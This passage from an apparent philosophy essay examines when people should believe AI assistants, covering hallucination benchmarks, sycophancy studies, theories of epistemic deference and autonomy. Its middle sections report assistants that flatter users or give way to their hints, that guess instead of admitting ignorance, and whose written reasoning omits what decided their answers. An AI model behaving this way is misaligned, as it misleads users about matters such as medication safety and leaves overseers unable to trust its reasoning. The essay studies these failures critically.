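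The reply may not satisfy Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025), who argue in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity* that relying on opaque AI undermines doctors' knowledge when the stakes are high, even though such systems are often very accurate. The reply is also harder to apply to assistants than to AlphaFold2. AlphaFold2 only predicts the shapes of proteins, which a laboratory can measure, whereas someone testing an assistant must first decide which of its many uses to test.

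### Which process has to be reliable

That decision raises an old difficulty for reliabilism, the generality problem. Every belief comes from a process that can be described in many ways, and how reliable the process is may depend on the description. Suppose a man recognises a friend across a street at dusk. He has used his eyesight, which is very reliable, but he has used it in poor light at fifty metres, which is less reliable. Under reliabilism, his belief is justified if the process is reliable, but the theory doesn't specify which description to use.

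We can describe how the woman formed her belief broadly, as asking an AI assistant, or more narrowly, as asking one company's assistant, in this month's version, with web search switched on, about drug interactions, in a question that may have hinted at the answer she wanted. Each added detail could change the error rate.

Web search, for instance, seems to make a large difference to accuracy. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports results for models that are now old. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 30.6% on factual questions it had to answer from memory and 73.2% on a test where it could search, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% and 83.8%. The two tests used different tasks, so searching doesn't explain the whole gap. Still, someone who knew only that a friend had "asked Claude" would have had little idea how far to believe her.

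Reliability also varies by topic. On an earlier edition of a knowledge test run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, the leading models in six subject areas, including health and law, came from three different laboratories. So an assistant could be reliable enough to believe about contracts but not about medicines. Reliability can also vary by place. Durán mentions IBM's Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended cancer treatments. It had some success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched the judgement of local doctors.

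One response, along the lines of a solution James Beebe proposed in 2004, is to keep adding details to the description of the process as long as they change the error rate. This fits how testers report health results separately because models do better or worse on health. But it has no clear stopping point. In full detail, the process is the woman asking this question of this version of the assistant at this moment. If the assistant always gives the same answer under those conditions, the process is either perfectly reliable or perfectly unreliable. Her belief would then be justified exactly when it was true, but the theory was supposed to distinguish justification from truth.

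For practical purposes, it may be enough for a tester to define the process by features that a user could notice or find out about, such as the version, the topic and the wording, and to ignore those that nobody could know in advance. This is no longer pure reliabilism, because what counts as the process now depends partly on what people can know. But it explains why a single score for an assistant is such weak evidence about any particular answer.

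### How often assistants are wrong

Artificial Analysis publishes one of the most widely used measures of hallucination. Its test consists of difficult questions in business, law, health and other fields, which a model may decline to answer. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of responses that were not fully correct, including refusals and partial answers. Among the leading models in late 2026, the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort.

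It is easy to read the second figure as saying that GPT-6.2 Astra gets 59% of its answers wrong. It actually means that when the model does not get a question right, it gives a wrong answer 59% of the time instead of admitting that it doesn't know. To find the share of all questions answered wrongly, one also needs the model's accuracy:

share of all questions answered wrongly = (1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate

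For example, Artificial Analysis gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The net score adds a point for each correct answer, subtracts one for each incorrect answer, and gives nothing for declining. Out of 100 questions, the model therefore got 79 right and about 12 wrong (79 − 12 = 67), and it declined the other nine or answered them only in part. Its hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the 21 questions it didn't get right, is about 57%, but it gave wrong answers to only about 12% of all questions. Someone who received a full answer from it would have been misled about 13% of the time (12 out of 91).

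So the model with the best net score on the test has a hallucination rate almost as high as GPT-6.2 Astra's. A low rate may just mean that a model rarely gives full answers. LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate on the board, 8%, but it is a tiny model that presumably contains far less knowledge than the leading ones. Suppose a model answers 40% of the questions correctly and has a hallucination rate of 4%. It would get only 2.4% of all questions wrong, and about 6% of its full answers would be wrong, but it would leave more than half the questions without a full answer. A patient deciding whether to take a tablet might well prefer this model, while a pub quiz team would prefer one that answers more questions.

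These figures change quickly. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate had fallen from 92% to 51% at maximum effort. Claude Fable 5.1 had 67% accuracy and a net score of 43 on an earlier leaderboard, which implies it got about 24% of the questions wrong, twice its successor's share. The question set has changed since then, but the change lowered most models' scores because the firm removed questions that had become too easy.

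Figures for the same model can also differ because testers measure different things. OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, and Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reports that the company changed the number after publication. OpenAI explained that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact version and set-up. Variation of that size cannot explain the gap between 4.2% and 51%, so the two figures evidently cover different kinds of mistake or question.

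These numbers don't measure the error rate in ordinary use, where questions are easier and assistants can search the web. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, came closer. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news and judged about 3,000 answers. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. The most common was poor sourcing, in 31%, while 20% had major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information. The assistants tested are now more than a year old, and news is especially hard because it changes daily. Still, searching the web does not remove all of an assistant's errors, and an accurate answer can cite a source that doesn't support it.

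### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues give two explanations, one for each stage of training.

In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. A system that could write only true sentences could also sort true sentences from false ones, so where sorting is hard, the writing will contain errors. Sorting is hardest for facts that follow no pattern. A model can learn spelling rules from millions of examples, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday from her name. Kalai and colleagues show that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model at this stage should be expected to get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Facts about an uncommon pair of medicines may be similar, though pharmacology has some patterns that birthdays lack.

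Later training could teach a model to say that it does not know. Kalai and colleagues argue that it often fails to because of how developers grade models. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A model that doesn't know someone's birthday has a one in 365 chance of a point if it guesses and no chance if it admits ignorance. Guessing therefore raises its expected score, as it would for a student taking an exam marked this way.

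As a remedy, they propose deducting points for wrong answers and telling the model how many. If a wrong answer loses c points and a correct one earns one point, a model that is right with probability p can expect p − (1 − p)c points from answering. This is more than zero only if p is greater than c / (1 + c). The model therefore gains on average by answering only if it is more than 50% confident when the penalty is one point, or more than 90% confident when the penalty is nine.

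Artificial Analysis deducts one point for a wrong answer, so even a model that judged its own chances perfectly would get its best net score by answering whenever it was at least slightly more likely to be right than wrong. That threshold may be sensible for trivia, but for the woman, a false "yes" could be far worse than "I don't know, ask a pharmacist", so she would want a much higher one. No single threshold suits every question, which is a reason for an assistant to say how sure it is.

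### When the answer depends on the user

Sycophancy makes the user part of the process whose reliability is in question. In the earlier calculation, a hint raised the share of unsafe pairs that the assistant approved from 20% to 60%. Suppose the woman now writes, "These are fine together, aren't they?", and that this also raises the share of safe pairs it approves, from 95% to 98%. Out of 1,000 pairs, 900 of them safe, it approves 882 safe ones and 60 unsafe ones, so the probability that an approved pair is safe is:

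882 / (882 + 60) ≈ 0.94

She was 90% confident before she asked, so she learned hardly anything from the answer. About one in 16 approved pairs is unsafe, compared with one in 44 when the user asked neutrally.

The assistant's overall accuracy barely reflects this. It is right about 922 times in 1,000 with the leading question and 935 times with the neutral question, using the earlier figures. A tester who looked only at overall accuracy might not think the difference worth reporting.

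This is awkward for reliabilism, because an assistant that approves every pair is right 90% of the time. If 90% is reliable enough, a woman who believes the assistant has a justified belief, even though its answer gives her no evidence. A reliabilist could raise the threshold, but an assistant that always says yes would still meet it on any subject where 99% of the answers are yes. It seems better to also require that the process would probably have given a different answer if the truth had been different. Robert Nozick included a similar condition in his 1981 account of knowledge. The sycophantic assistant fails this requirement because it approves most of the unsafe pairs.

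The 60% figure is invented, but researchers have measured the tendency it illustrates. In *SycEval* (2025), Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues questioned three models about mathematics and medicine and then disputed their answers. The models gave way in 58% of cases. They switched to a correct answer in 44% of all cases and to an incorrect one in about 15%. Giving way therefore improved answers more often than it worsened them, but only because the person objecting was often right. When the user is mistaken, giving way has the opposite effect.

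Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *When helpfulness backfires*, asked five models to write advice telling people to avoid one drug and take another instead, even though these were the brand and generic names of the same drug. The models could match the two names, but some still complied every time. Compliance fell when the researchers told the models that they were allowed to refuse and should first recall the relevant facts. This suggests that a user can sometimes make an assistant more reliable by asking differently.

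Both studies used models that companies have since replaced. The more recent *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models were about 50% more likely than people to endorse what users said they had done. This measures approval more than accuracy, and it can't be converted into an error rate for questions about tablets.

For a reliabilist, then, two people can ask the same version of the same assistant about the same medicines, and only one may end up with a justified belief. Unlike an overnight update, though, the wording of a question is under the user's control. She can leave out what she hopes to hear, even if she doesn't know how much it would have affected the answer.

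### Testing an answer when nobody knows the right one

Everything so far assumes that somebody can find out which answers are correct. Often nobody can, for example when a user asks which of two candidates to hire. Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, propose testing such answers by seeing what it takes to change them.

Their tests apply to choices between two options and have four levels. The first repeats the same question ten times. The second rewords it without changing the decision, for instance by swapping the order of the options or asking which is worse instead of which is better. The third makes the question more specific, so that a question about managers becomes one about HR managers. The fourth broadens it or moves it to a related group, such as employees in general. A recommendation that changes under repetition or rewording gets the lowest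 grade, "no warrant". One that survives those tests but changes in a more specific case has "conditional warrant", so the user should find out which case applies to her. A recommendation that changes only when the question moves beyond the original context has "basic warrant", and one that never changes has "strong warrant".

Vardi and Sedoc applied the tests to 100 everyday and professional choices and seven models. The weakest model, Llama 3.1 8B, changed its recommendation under repetition or rewording on 81 of the 100 questions. The strongest, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so on 25, and only 36 of its recommendations passed every test. The models' stated confidence was a poor guide to whether their recommendations would stay the same. Two models said they were 100% confident when asked whether a musician should prefer to sell 100 tickets for a 100-seat venue or 750 for a 1,000-seat venue, then failed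 the repetition and rewording tests. Another model was only 45% confident in its choice between Spanish and Russian as the more useful language to learn, but kept to that choice throughout.

To check the grades against human judgment, Vardi and Sedoc asked 63 people to make the same choices. For six of the seven models, people agreed with one another more on questions where the model's recommendation had a higher grade, with moderate correlations of 0.37 to 0.59. This is some evidence that the tests measure more than a model's quirks, though people can agree and still be wrong. Vardi and Sedoc add that a model may reasonably change its recommendation when two options are about equally good.

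The woman could try a rough version of this at home, although her question has a correct answer. She could ask again in a new conversation, then ask whether the combination is dangerous instead of whether it is safe. She could also mention her age and other conditions, since a remedy that suits most adults may not suit someone with kidney disease. If the answer changed when she reworded the question, she would have good reason to stop relying on it. If it stayed the same, she would have learned much less, because a model that had learned a false claim about her medicine could repeat it as consistently as a true one.

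## How far to defer to a source that is usually right

Suppose the woman with the cold knows that the assistant is right about medicines more often than she is. The assistant says the two medicines are fine together, but she half remembers a pharmacist telling her to avoid this kind of remedy. She could treat the memory as a small reason against the answer and be a little less confident than the assistant's record alone would make her. Or she could set the memory aside and believe the assistant as firmly as she would if she had no opinion of her own. Philosophers have argued about this choice, mostly with human experts in mind, since Linda Zagzebski published a book on it in 2012.

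### Preemption

An epistemic authority is someone in a much better position than another person to find out the truth about a subject. *Epistemic Authority* (Jäger, 2022) points out that the gap has to be substantial, so someone who is right 80% of the time is not normally an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time. But an authority need not be an expert. A grandmother who knows very little zoology can be an authority for her grandson on how fish breathe.

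Preemption means letting an authority's view replace one's own reasons instead of adding to them. Zagzebski adapted the idea from Joseph Raz, who thought that political authorities give people preemptive reasons for action. According to Zagzebski (2014), *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, a person can treat someone as an authority if she conscientiously judges that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing what the other believes than by working it out herself. She should then adopt the other's belief and stop basing her own on anything else. The woman would still remember the pharmacist, but the memory would no longer affect her belief about the remedy. Zagzebski allows that even a GPS can be authoritative in this way, although she thinks authority between people involves something more.

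The main argument for preemption appeals to track records:

1. The authority is right about questions of this kind more often than the user is.
2. If the user always adopts the authority's answer, she will be right as often as the authority is.
3. If she weighs its answer against her own reasons, she will sometimes reject it.
4. When she rejects it, she is more likely to be wrong than the authority is.
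5. So weighing her own reasons makes her less accurate than always adopting the answer.
6. So her own reasons should play no part in what she believes.

In Raz's version, an investor is deciding whether to sell shares on an adviser's recommendation. Arnon Keren, who accepts preemption but not this argument for it, objects that an investor must either sell or not sell, whereas a believer can also suspend judgment. By doing so in some of the cases where she and the authority disagree, she would avoid some false beliefs. Zagzebski replies that the authority can suspend judgment too, so the believer should believe what the authority believes and suspend judgment when the authority does. This is a good reply if the authority admits when it doesn't know. It is weaker for an AI model that tends to guess, because the user may have reason to suspend judgment more often than the model does.

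Premise 4 is true on average, but it may be false of a user who can tell which of the authority's answers are mistaken. There is also a gap between 5 and 6. Two people can give the same answer with different degrees of confidence, so even if the woman should always side with the assistant, her memory of the pharmacist might still be a good reason to be less sure. In *The Epistemic Authority of Practice*, Popowicz explains how a preemptionist would close the gap. If an authority is 78% confident of something and a layperson lets her own doubts lower that figure, her figure is less likely to be right than the authority's. But this assumes that the authority has already taken account of the reasons for her doubts.

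### The total evidence view

On the total evidence view, an authority's word is one strong reason to weigh with the rest. Jennifer Lackey thinks we should always treat it this way. Christoph Jäger allows that preemption can be appropriate when a person has no idea of the answer and knows that the authority is highly reliable. But he thinks we aren't generally justified in assuming that an authority has already considered a layperson's reasons.

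Jäger tells a story from the philosopher Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot had to plan a long flight. After careful calculation, he decided to pass a certain point at 9,500 feet. His instructor, who knew the route by heart, called this nonsense and told him that 5,500 feet was enough and that he should go another way. The instructor then took off without giving a reason, and Bocheński followed him. Jäger thinks the story suggests that the trainee had good reasons the instructor had never considered.

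How likely this is depends on the subject. Popowicz contrasts asking Peter Higgs about particle physics with asking a doctor about one's own illness. A layperson's observations of everyday objects have no bearing on how quarks behave, but a patient knows about symptoms that the doctor can learn of only from her. The woman is more like the patient, because the assistant has no information about her situation beyond what she has typed.

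Katherine Dormandy thinks a layperson can safely assume that an authority has already considered any reasons against its view. Her objection to preemption concerns people who already agree with the authority. Suppose the woman had concluded from the leaflet that the combination was safe, and then asked the assistant, which agreed. Preemption would require her to stop basing her belief on the leaflet. That seems to leave her belief worse supported, since the leaflet and the assistant together support it better than the assistant alone, and the leaflet would still support it if the assistant turned out to be unreliable. Preemptionists answer that she would be counting the same evidence twice if the assistant had relied on the leaflet too. Jäger replies that the leaflet's approval of the combination is one reason and an authority's finding the leaflet convincing is another. The two reasons are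 different, but the second adds much less than an independent opinion would.

Critics also say that preemption leaves people defenceless against absurd advice. If a trusted doctor tells a patient to take 4,000 pills a day, Zagzebski thinks the patient should stop treating the doctor as an authority. But to see that the advice is absurd, the patient seems to need the very medical beliefs she was supposed to set aside. Grundmann's *Preemptive Authority* defends preemption against this challenge while denying that laypeople may use reasons from the expert's own field. According to Jäger, Grundmann would let them reject a claim because other authorities disagree, because the reasoning contains a logical mistake, or because the claim conflicts with another discipline. Someone alone with an AI assistant may have none of these reasons available, and it would be strange if she then had to take the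 advice about the pills seriously.

### Whether an AI can be an authority

Rico Hauswald's 2025 article *Artificial Epistemic Authorities* assesses the arguments for and against treating AI systems as authorities. Hauswald favours a functional account, on which an authority is something in a better position to provide reliable knowledge. A system with no beliefs or intentions could therefore be an authority.

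Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, objects that language models cannot be authorities if they cannot take responsibility or be held accountable. Hauswald replied in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective (2026), asking in the title why there shouldn't be reliable "bullshit machines". The question is fair, since Lackey's Bertha makes accurate statements without trying to tell the truth.

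*Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues that AI systems lack the understanding and intellectual abilities that expertise requires, but that a person who has learned to use such a system well can form a hybrid with it, and that this hybrid can be both an expert and an authority. In *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, Majszak and Sartori (2026) reply to a different critic. They argue that AI can be a source of epistemic authority without being an expert, and that something could be both an instrument and an expert.

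The functional account seems to be enough for the woman's purposes. The track-record argument depends only on how often the authority is right, so if it works for a pharmacist, it works for any source with the same record. The hybrid proposal raises the further question of whether a person and an AI together are right more often than the AI alone.

### Lange's case against AI preemption

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, accepts that some AI systems may be authorities but denies that users should let AI outputs replace their own reasons for belief, which is known as preemption. Lange argues that three standard objections to preemption apply more strongly to AI, largely because its workings are opaque.

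Human authorities do not know everything, so they may overlook a layperson's good reasons. But Lange thinks users will tend to assume that an AI system with an excellent record and hidden workings has already taken into account whatever they know. They may then defer to it more completely than they would to a doctor, whose limits are easier to see.

Preemption can also trap people who trust the wrong authorities. Lackey's examples are people who grew up among white supremacists or terrorists and choose their authorities accordingly. Lange adds that AI systems can shape what users see, and that they do not show signs such as hesitation or self-doubt, which help people notice when human authorities are beyond their competence.

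Finally, preemption requires people to give up their own grounds for a belief. A doctor who defers to a colleague can usually reconstruct some of the colleague's reasoning. Lange says that a doctor who defers to a system that returns only a diagnosis gives up her own reasons without getting any to replace them.

The first two objections are largely predictions about how users will behave, and Lange offers no experiments to support them. A preemptionist could answer that people who think an AI is infallible are misjudging its authority, which is a mistake on any view. The objection about lost reasons is harder to answer this way, because it would apply even to a user who judged the system's reliability perfectly.

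Lange's alternative is that users should defer to an AI authority by default, but withhold or reconsider their deference in four circumstances:

- the question lies outside the area in which someone has validated the system;
- there is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making errors;
- a comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees;
- the user has reasons of her own that the system plausibly did not consider.

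The woman's memory of the pharmacist seems to meet the last condition, since she never mentioned it to the assistant. Lange suggests that a user in her position could either weigh the new reason herself or give it to the AI and ask again. The second option is risky with a sycophantic assistant, which might accept a bad objection. However, her assistant may not qualify as an authority in the first place, because it is unclear whether anyone has validated a general-purpose assistant for questions like hers. Lange concedes that few current systems qualify, and cites narrow medical imaging tools as an example of those that come close.

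This rule is closer to preemption than Lange's name for it, a "total evidence view", suggests. If none of the four conditions holds, the user defers, and her own reasons make no difference. Lange and a moderate preemptionist therefore disagree mainly about what should happen when the user has information that the system lacks.

### Assistants that show their reasoning

Lange's claim that AI gives no reasons fits a program that takes a scan and returns "malignant", but it fits current assistants less well. Many write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and some let users read it or a summary of it. They can also express uncertainty.

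A model's written reasoning is a doubtful guide to how it reached its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic put hints about the answer into multiple-choice questions. In cases where the model had evidently used the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39% of the time. Newer models have replaced both, but the experiment shows that fluent reasoning can leave out what decided the answer.

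However, a reason can be useful to someone even if it played no part in producing the answer. Suppose the assistant tells the woman that the remedy is safe because it contains only paracetamol, which does not interact with her prescription. She can read the ingredients on the packet. If they include a decongestant, she has found a mistake. If they list only paracetamol, part of her belief now rests on something she has seen for herself. Lange's objection about lost reasons is therefore much weaker when an assistant gives reasons that the user can assess. It still applies if she cannot judge any step of the explanation, but then she would be no better off with a pharmacist's.

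### A worked example

The two views are easier to compare with numbers. Suppose a user answers yes-or-no questions of some kind correctly 70% of the time, and an assistant answers them correctly 90% of the time. Suppose also that yes and no are equally likely to be right, that each party is equally good at both, and that their errors are independent. Out of 100 questions, the results should be:

| | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
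|---|---|---|
| User right | 63 | 7 |
| User wrong | 27 | 3 |

The user and the assistant agree on 66 questions and are right about 63 of them, or 95%. They disagree on 34, and the assistant is right about 27 of those, or 79%.

A preemptionist would adopt the assistant's answer every time, with 90% confidence. A user who weighs all the evidence would also adopt it every time, because the assistant is much more likely to be right even when she and the assistant disagree. But she would be 95% confident when they agree and 79% confident when they don't. Both users get 90 questions right. The second user's confidence is more informative, because it is lower on the questions where the assistant is more likely to be wrong.

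The difference can affect what people do. Suppose the woman would take the remedy only if she were at least 85% confident that it was safe. As a preemptionist, she would take it whenever the assistant said it was safe. On the total evidence view, she would take it only if she had also thought it was safe herself, and otherwise she would ring a pharmacist.

The 95% and 79% figures assume that the user's errors and the assistant's are independent. Suppose instead that the assistant is wrong only about the hardest questions, and the user gets all of those wrong too. They then agree on 80 of 100 questions and are right about 70 of those 80, or 87.5%, and the assistant is right whenever they disagree. Agreement should now make the user slightly less confident than the assistant's overall record of 90% would, and disagreement should make her certain that the assistant is right. If she had told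 the assistant her opinion first and it tended to go along with her, their agreement would be even weaker evidence. A user who doesn't know how the errors overlap may do best to use the 90% figure in every case, which modestly supports preemption.

In the original example, she can do better than 90 only by overriding more of the assistant's mistakes than its correct answers. If she always follows her own opinion when they disagree, she gets 70 right. If she follows it in a random half of those cases, she gets 80. She gains an answer each time she overrides one of the assistant's seven mistakes, and loses one each time she overrides one of its 27 correct answers. If she spots five of the seven mistakes but also overrides five correct answers, she still gets 90. If she spots five and overrides only one correct answer, she gets 94. The most she could get is 97, because she has no warning about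 the three questions they both get wrong. Premise 4 of the track-record argument therefore holds only for users who cannot pick out the assistant's mistakes.

### People and AI deciding together

Experiments suggest that people often can't tell when to defer to an AI. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Combinations tended to gain when people were better than the AI at the task, and to lose when the AI was better.

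Two of the experiments illustrate the pattern. When people tried to identify fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone, the AI was right 73% of the time, and the two together were right 69% of the time. When they classified pictures of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. The people who knew about birds could apparently tell when to ignore the AI, while the people judging reviews rejected some of its correct answers. Most of these systems were much weaker than current assistants, so the averages are now mainly of historical interest. But the pattern is what one would expect from the arithmetic, and as AI improves, more tasks may come to resemble the hotel reviews.

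Trials with doctors have given mixed results. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 physicians written cases to diagnose. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 76%, and those with only their usual resources scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored about 92%. The physicians who could use it gained almost nothing, even though it did much better than they did on these cases.

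Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tried a more structured arrangement with 70 clinicians. Their system produced its own assessment and listed where it agreed and disagreed with the clinician's. Clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, those who gave their own first 82%, and those with conventional resources 75%. The AI alone scored 90%. Presenting the disagreements openly seems to have helped, but the clinicians still did not outperform the AI.

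These results give preemption only limited support. On average the doctors would have scored higher by copying the AI's answers, but a written case already contains the relevant facts, so they had nothing to add of the kind that Popowicz's patient has. In a clinic, they might notice that a patient is short of breath or has misunderstood a question. We also learn little from the trials about what happens when the AI is wrong. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested that in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning*, with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all trained in using AI. Those who received recommendations with deliberate errors in half of the cases scored 73%, compared with 85% for those who received error-free recommendations. A preemptionist can fairly reply that a source with errors in half its cases is no authority, but the doctors had no warning that the recommendations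 had become unreliable.

### Trust as an unquestioning attitude

A preemptionist still has to decide, at least once, that the source is an authority. In practice, people who use a source every day stop asking whether it is one. In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* (2022), C. Thi Nguyen argues that trusting something often means relying on it without stopping to consider whether it will fail. A climber trusts her rope in this sense if she thinks about the next hold and not about the rope. She can do this without attributing goodwill to the rope.

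This differs from the trust people place in a friend who promises to wake them up, and Nguyen accepts that there is more than one kind of trust. It explains why people can feel something like betrayal when an object fails them. By relying on it unquestioningly, they had made it almost a part of themselves, like their memory or their hands. Someone can also trust a thing in this sense even if she would call it unreliable when asked. A user might tell a pollster that assistants make things up, and that evening believe without question what one says about her tablets.

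Nguyen defends the attitude because people have limited time and attention and could not get through a day if they questioned everything. But it also makes them vulnerable, since they let what they trust shape their thinking without checking it. Lange's four conditions protect only users who keep checking whether the conditions hold, and someone who trusts an assistant as the climber trusts her rope will not notice that a question lies outside the assistant's competence. The climber can reasonably stop thinking about her rope on the rock face because she inspected it on the ground. Users of assistants might do the equivalent by deciding in advance which kinds of answer to take on trust and which always to check.

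### Choosing between models

Suppose the woman asks two assistants that are each right 90% of the time and make independent errors, and they disagree. Their answers cancel out, so if she is right 70% of the time, she should be 70% confident in her own opinion. She is then relying on the reasons that preemption required her to set aside. A preemptionist can reply that preemption lapses when authorities conflict, so she may use those reasons again. But if she has lost the habit of forming her own opinions, she will have no reasons to use.

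She could also try to work out which assistant is more likely to be right. Watson (2025) argues in *Expert Authority and Objectivity* that the public is not equipped to settle disagreements between experts. Alvin Goldman (2001) is more hopeful in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, and lists five things a novice can consider: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each, what people who assess expertise say about them, their interests and biases, and their past records.

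A novice usually can't tell whether an expert's premises are true. But she may notice that one expert answers the other's objections while the other just repeats himself, and Goldman thought this could be indirect evidence of who knows more. It is poor evidence about language models, since they can argue fluently for either side of a question. The woman could test this by asking each assistant to defend the other's answer. If both do it well, how smoothly they argue doesn't show which answer is right.

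Goldman's point about numbers carries over better. He imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever he says. A thousand followers add no evidence to the guru's word, because they would have agreed with him whether or not he was right. A second expert's agreement adds evidence only if that expert would have been less likely to agree had the claim been false. Two models can meet this test to some extent even if they learned from much of the same text. If one of them looks up the drugs in a database and would have reported any warning it found there, its agreement adds some evidence.

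On past records, Goldman observed that claims a novice cannot assess can later become easy to check. A novice who cannot follow an astronomer's calculation of an eclipse can still look at the sky on the day. She can rarely check claims about drug interactions this way, so she would have to depend on people who assess the models, and deciding which assessors to believe is the same problem. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025) identifies a related tension between using evidence to identify an authority and then believing what it says on its authority. The tension is milder if the evidence concerns the source rather than the question, as when she prefers the assistant that performed better in a hospital's tests.

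She could even ask a third model which of the two to believe. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, tested how well seven models rely on imperfect partners. Each of the 324 scenarios required three decisions, such as whether to delegate, check or take over. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice all three times in 97% of the scenarios, but some others did so in fewer than 60%. A common mistake was to buy checks that weren't worth the cost. In one scenario, six of the seven bought a test that cost 0.30 and reduced the expected loss by only 0.046. The scenarios also set out the rules by which partners succeeded or failed and the cost of each action, but the woman has no such information about her two assistants.

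## What epistemic autonomy is

A user who always follows a better-informed assistant may end up with more true beliefs than she could reach alone, but many people would hesitate to say that she thinks for herself. Nearly 30 scholars at Princeton, Harvard and Yale once signed an open letter urging new students to think for themselves. Matheson and Lougheed, in their *Introduction* to a collection of essays on epistemic autonomy, think this is clearly good advice in some sense, but that it is hard to say what following it involves. Philosophers disagree mainly about how much a person can depend on others and still govern her own beliefs and inquiries.

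### The self-sufficient knower

On the most demanding view, an autonomous person takes nobody's word. Matheson and Lougheed find this idea in Descartes, who told inquirers not to rely on the ideas of others, and in Locke, who held that other people's opinions do not give us knowledge even when they are true. Zagzebski, however, denies that the works of Descartes, Locke or Kant support an ideal of self-reliance. Elizabeth Fricker's 2006 paper "Testimony and Epistemic Autonomy" gives the usual modern statement of the view, describing someone who "takes no one else's word for anything" and believes only what she has found out with her own faculties.

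Fricker argued that people could not live like this. To decide about the cold remedy, the woman would have to work out the chemistry and then run her own drug trials. She could not even be sure of her own date of birth. Fricker wrote that a human being who tried to live this way would be "either paranoid, or severely cognitively lacking, or deeply rationally incoherent". Fricker (2014) explains in *Epistemic Trust in Oneself and Others* how the incoherence can arise. If the woman believes that her pharmacist would not call the combination safe unless he knew it was, and she hears him call it safe, she can avoid believing that it is safe only by refusing to draw an obvious conclusion.

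Self-sufficiency might still seem attractive for a being powerful enough to find out at first hand everything that people now learn from one another, because she would never be at risk from anyone else's lies or mistakes. Zagzebski (2013), in *Self-trust and the natural desire for truth*, reads Fricker as accepting this ideal and settling for less only because humans are limited. But for people, as Hardwig saw, depending less on others means knowing less, so the ideal is a poor guide to how they should live.

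Fricker's alternative is that a hearer may properly defer to a speaker who is sincere, in a position to know, and better placed than she is, provided that no equally qualified person disagrees. The hearer must also recognise that these conditions hold. She therefore stays in charge of her beliefs by judging whom to believe, though it is unclear how a user could apply the sincerity condition to an assistant that may have no intentions.

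### From trusting oneself to trusting others

Zagzebski argues that people who trust their own faculties are committed to trusting other people's. She starts from the premise that nobody can show that their faculties are reliable without using them. A man can check his memory against his diary, but he needs his eyes to read it. People therefore have to trust their faculties as a whole before they have any independent evidence that they are reliable.

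An "extreme epistemic egoist" never treats another person's belief as a reason to believe anything. But she will find that some people are reliable by using the same senses and reasoning she relies on for her other beliefs. If she trusts these faculties, she has to accept that she may believe those people. Zagzebski calls someone who accepts this, but sees no obligation to believe anyone, a strong egoist. This position is also unstable. If a strong egoist concludes, using her own faculties, that a source is reliable, and has no reason for doubt, then trusting those faculties means accepting that she ought to believe the source. A weak egoist accepts that obligation, but only where she has evidence of reliability. Zagzebski classes Fricker as a weak egoist.

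Zagzebski then argues from self-trust to trust in others. The weak egoist trusts herself in advance of evidence when she is conscientious, that is, when she is trying carefully to get at the truth. Other people have similar faculties and can be just as conscientious. Unless she favours her own faculties merely because they are hers, she should trust other conscientious people in advance of evidence too.

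Fricker rejects this last step. She imagines someone fleeing a predator whose only escape is across a rotten-looking bridge. He has to trust the bridge, but he can consistently refuse to cross other rotten-looking bridges when nothing is chasing him. Similarly, we have to rely on our own faculties but can choose whether to rely on other people's. Fricker also denies that being human makes people equally reliable. In her view, the justification for trusting them usually comes from what we have learned about them.

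The bridge is a good reply to the last step, but it doesn't affect the earlier ones, which are enough to refute the idea of a self-sufficient knower. Even if the last step worked, it would not help someone decide whether to trust an assistant. That step extends trust to others who share one's faculties and concern for truth, and a user has little reason to think that an assistant shares either. On both philosophers' views, she would need evidence about the assistant.

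### Four people with the same belief

If people can be autonomous while relying on others, an account of autonomy should identify which kinds of reliance are compatible with it. Suppose four people take the same prescription as the woman with the cold, and each correctly believes that the remedy is safe to take with it.

Ruth is a retired chemist. She reads about how the body breaks down the two drugs and works out that neither will affect the other.

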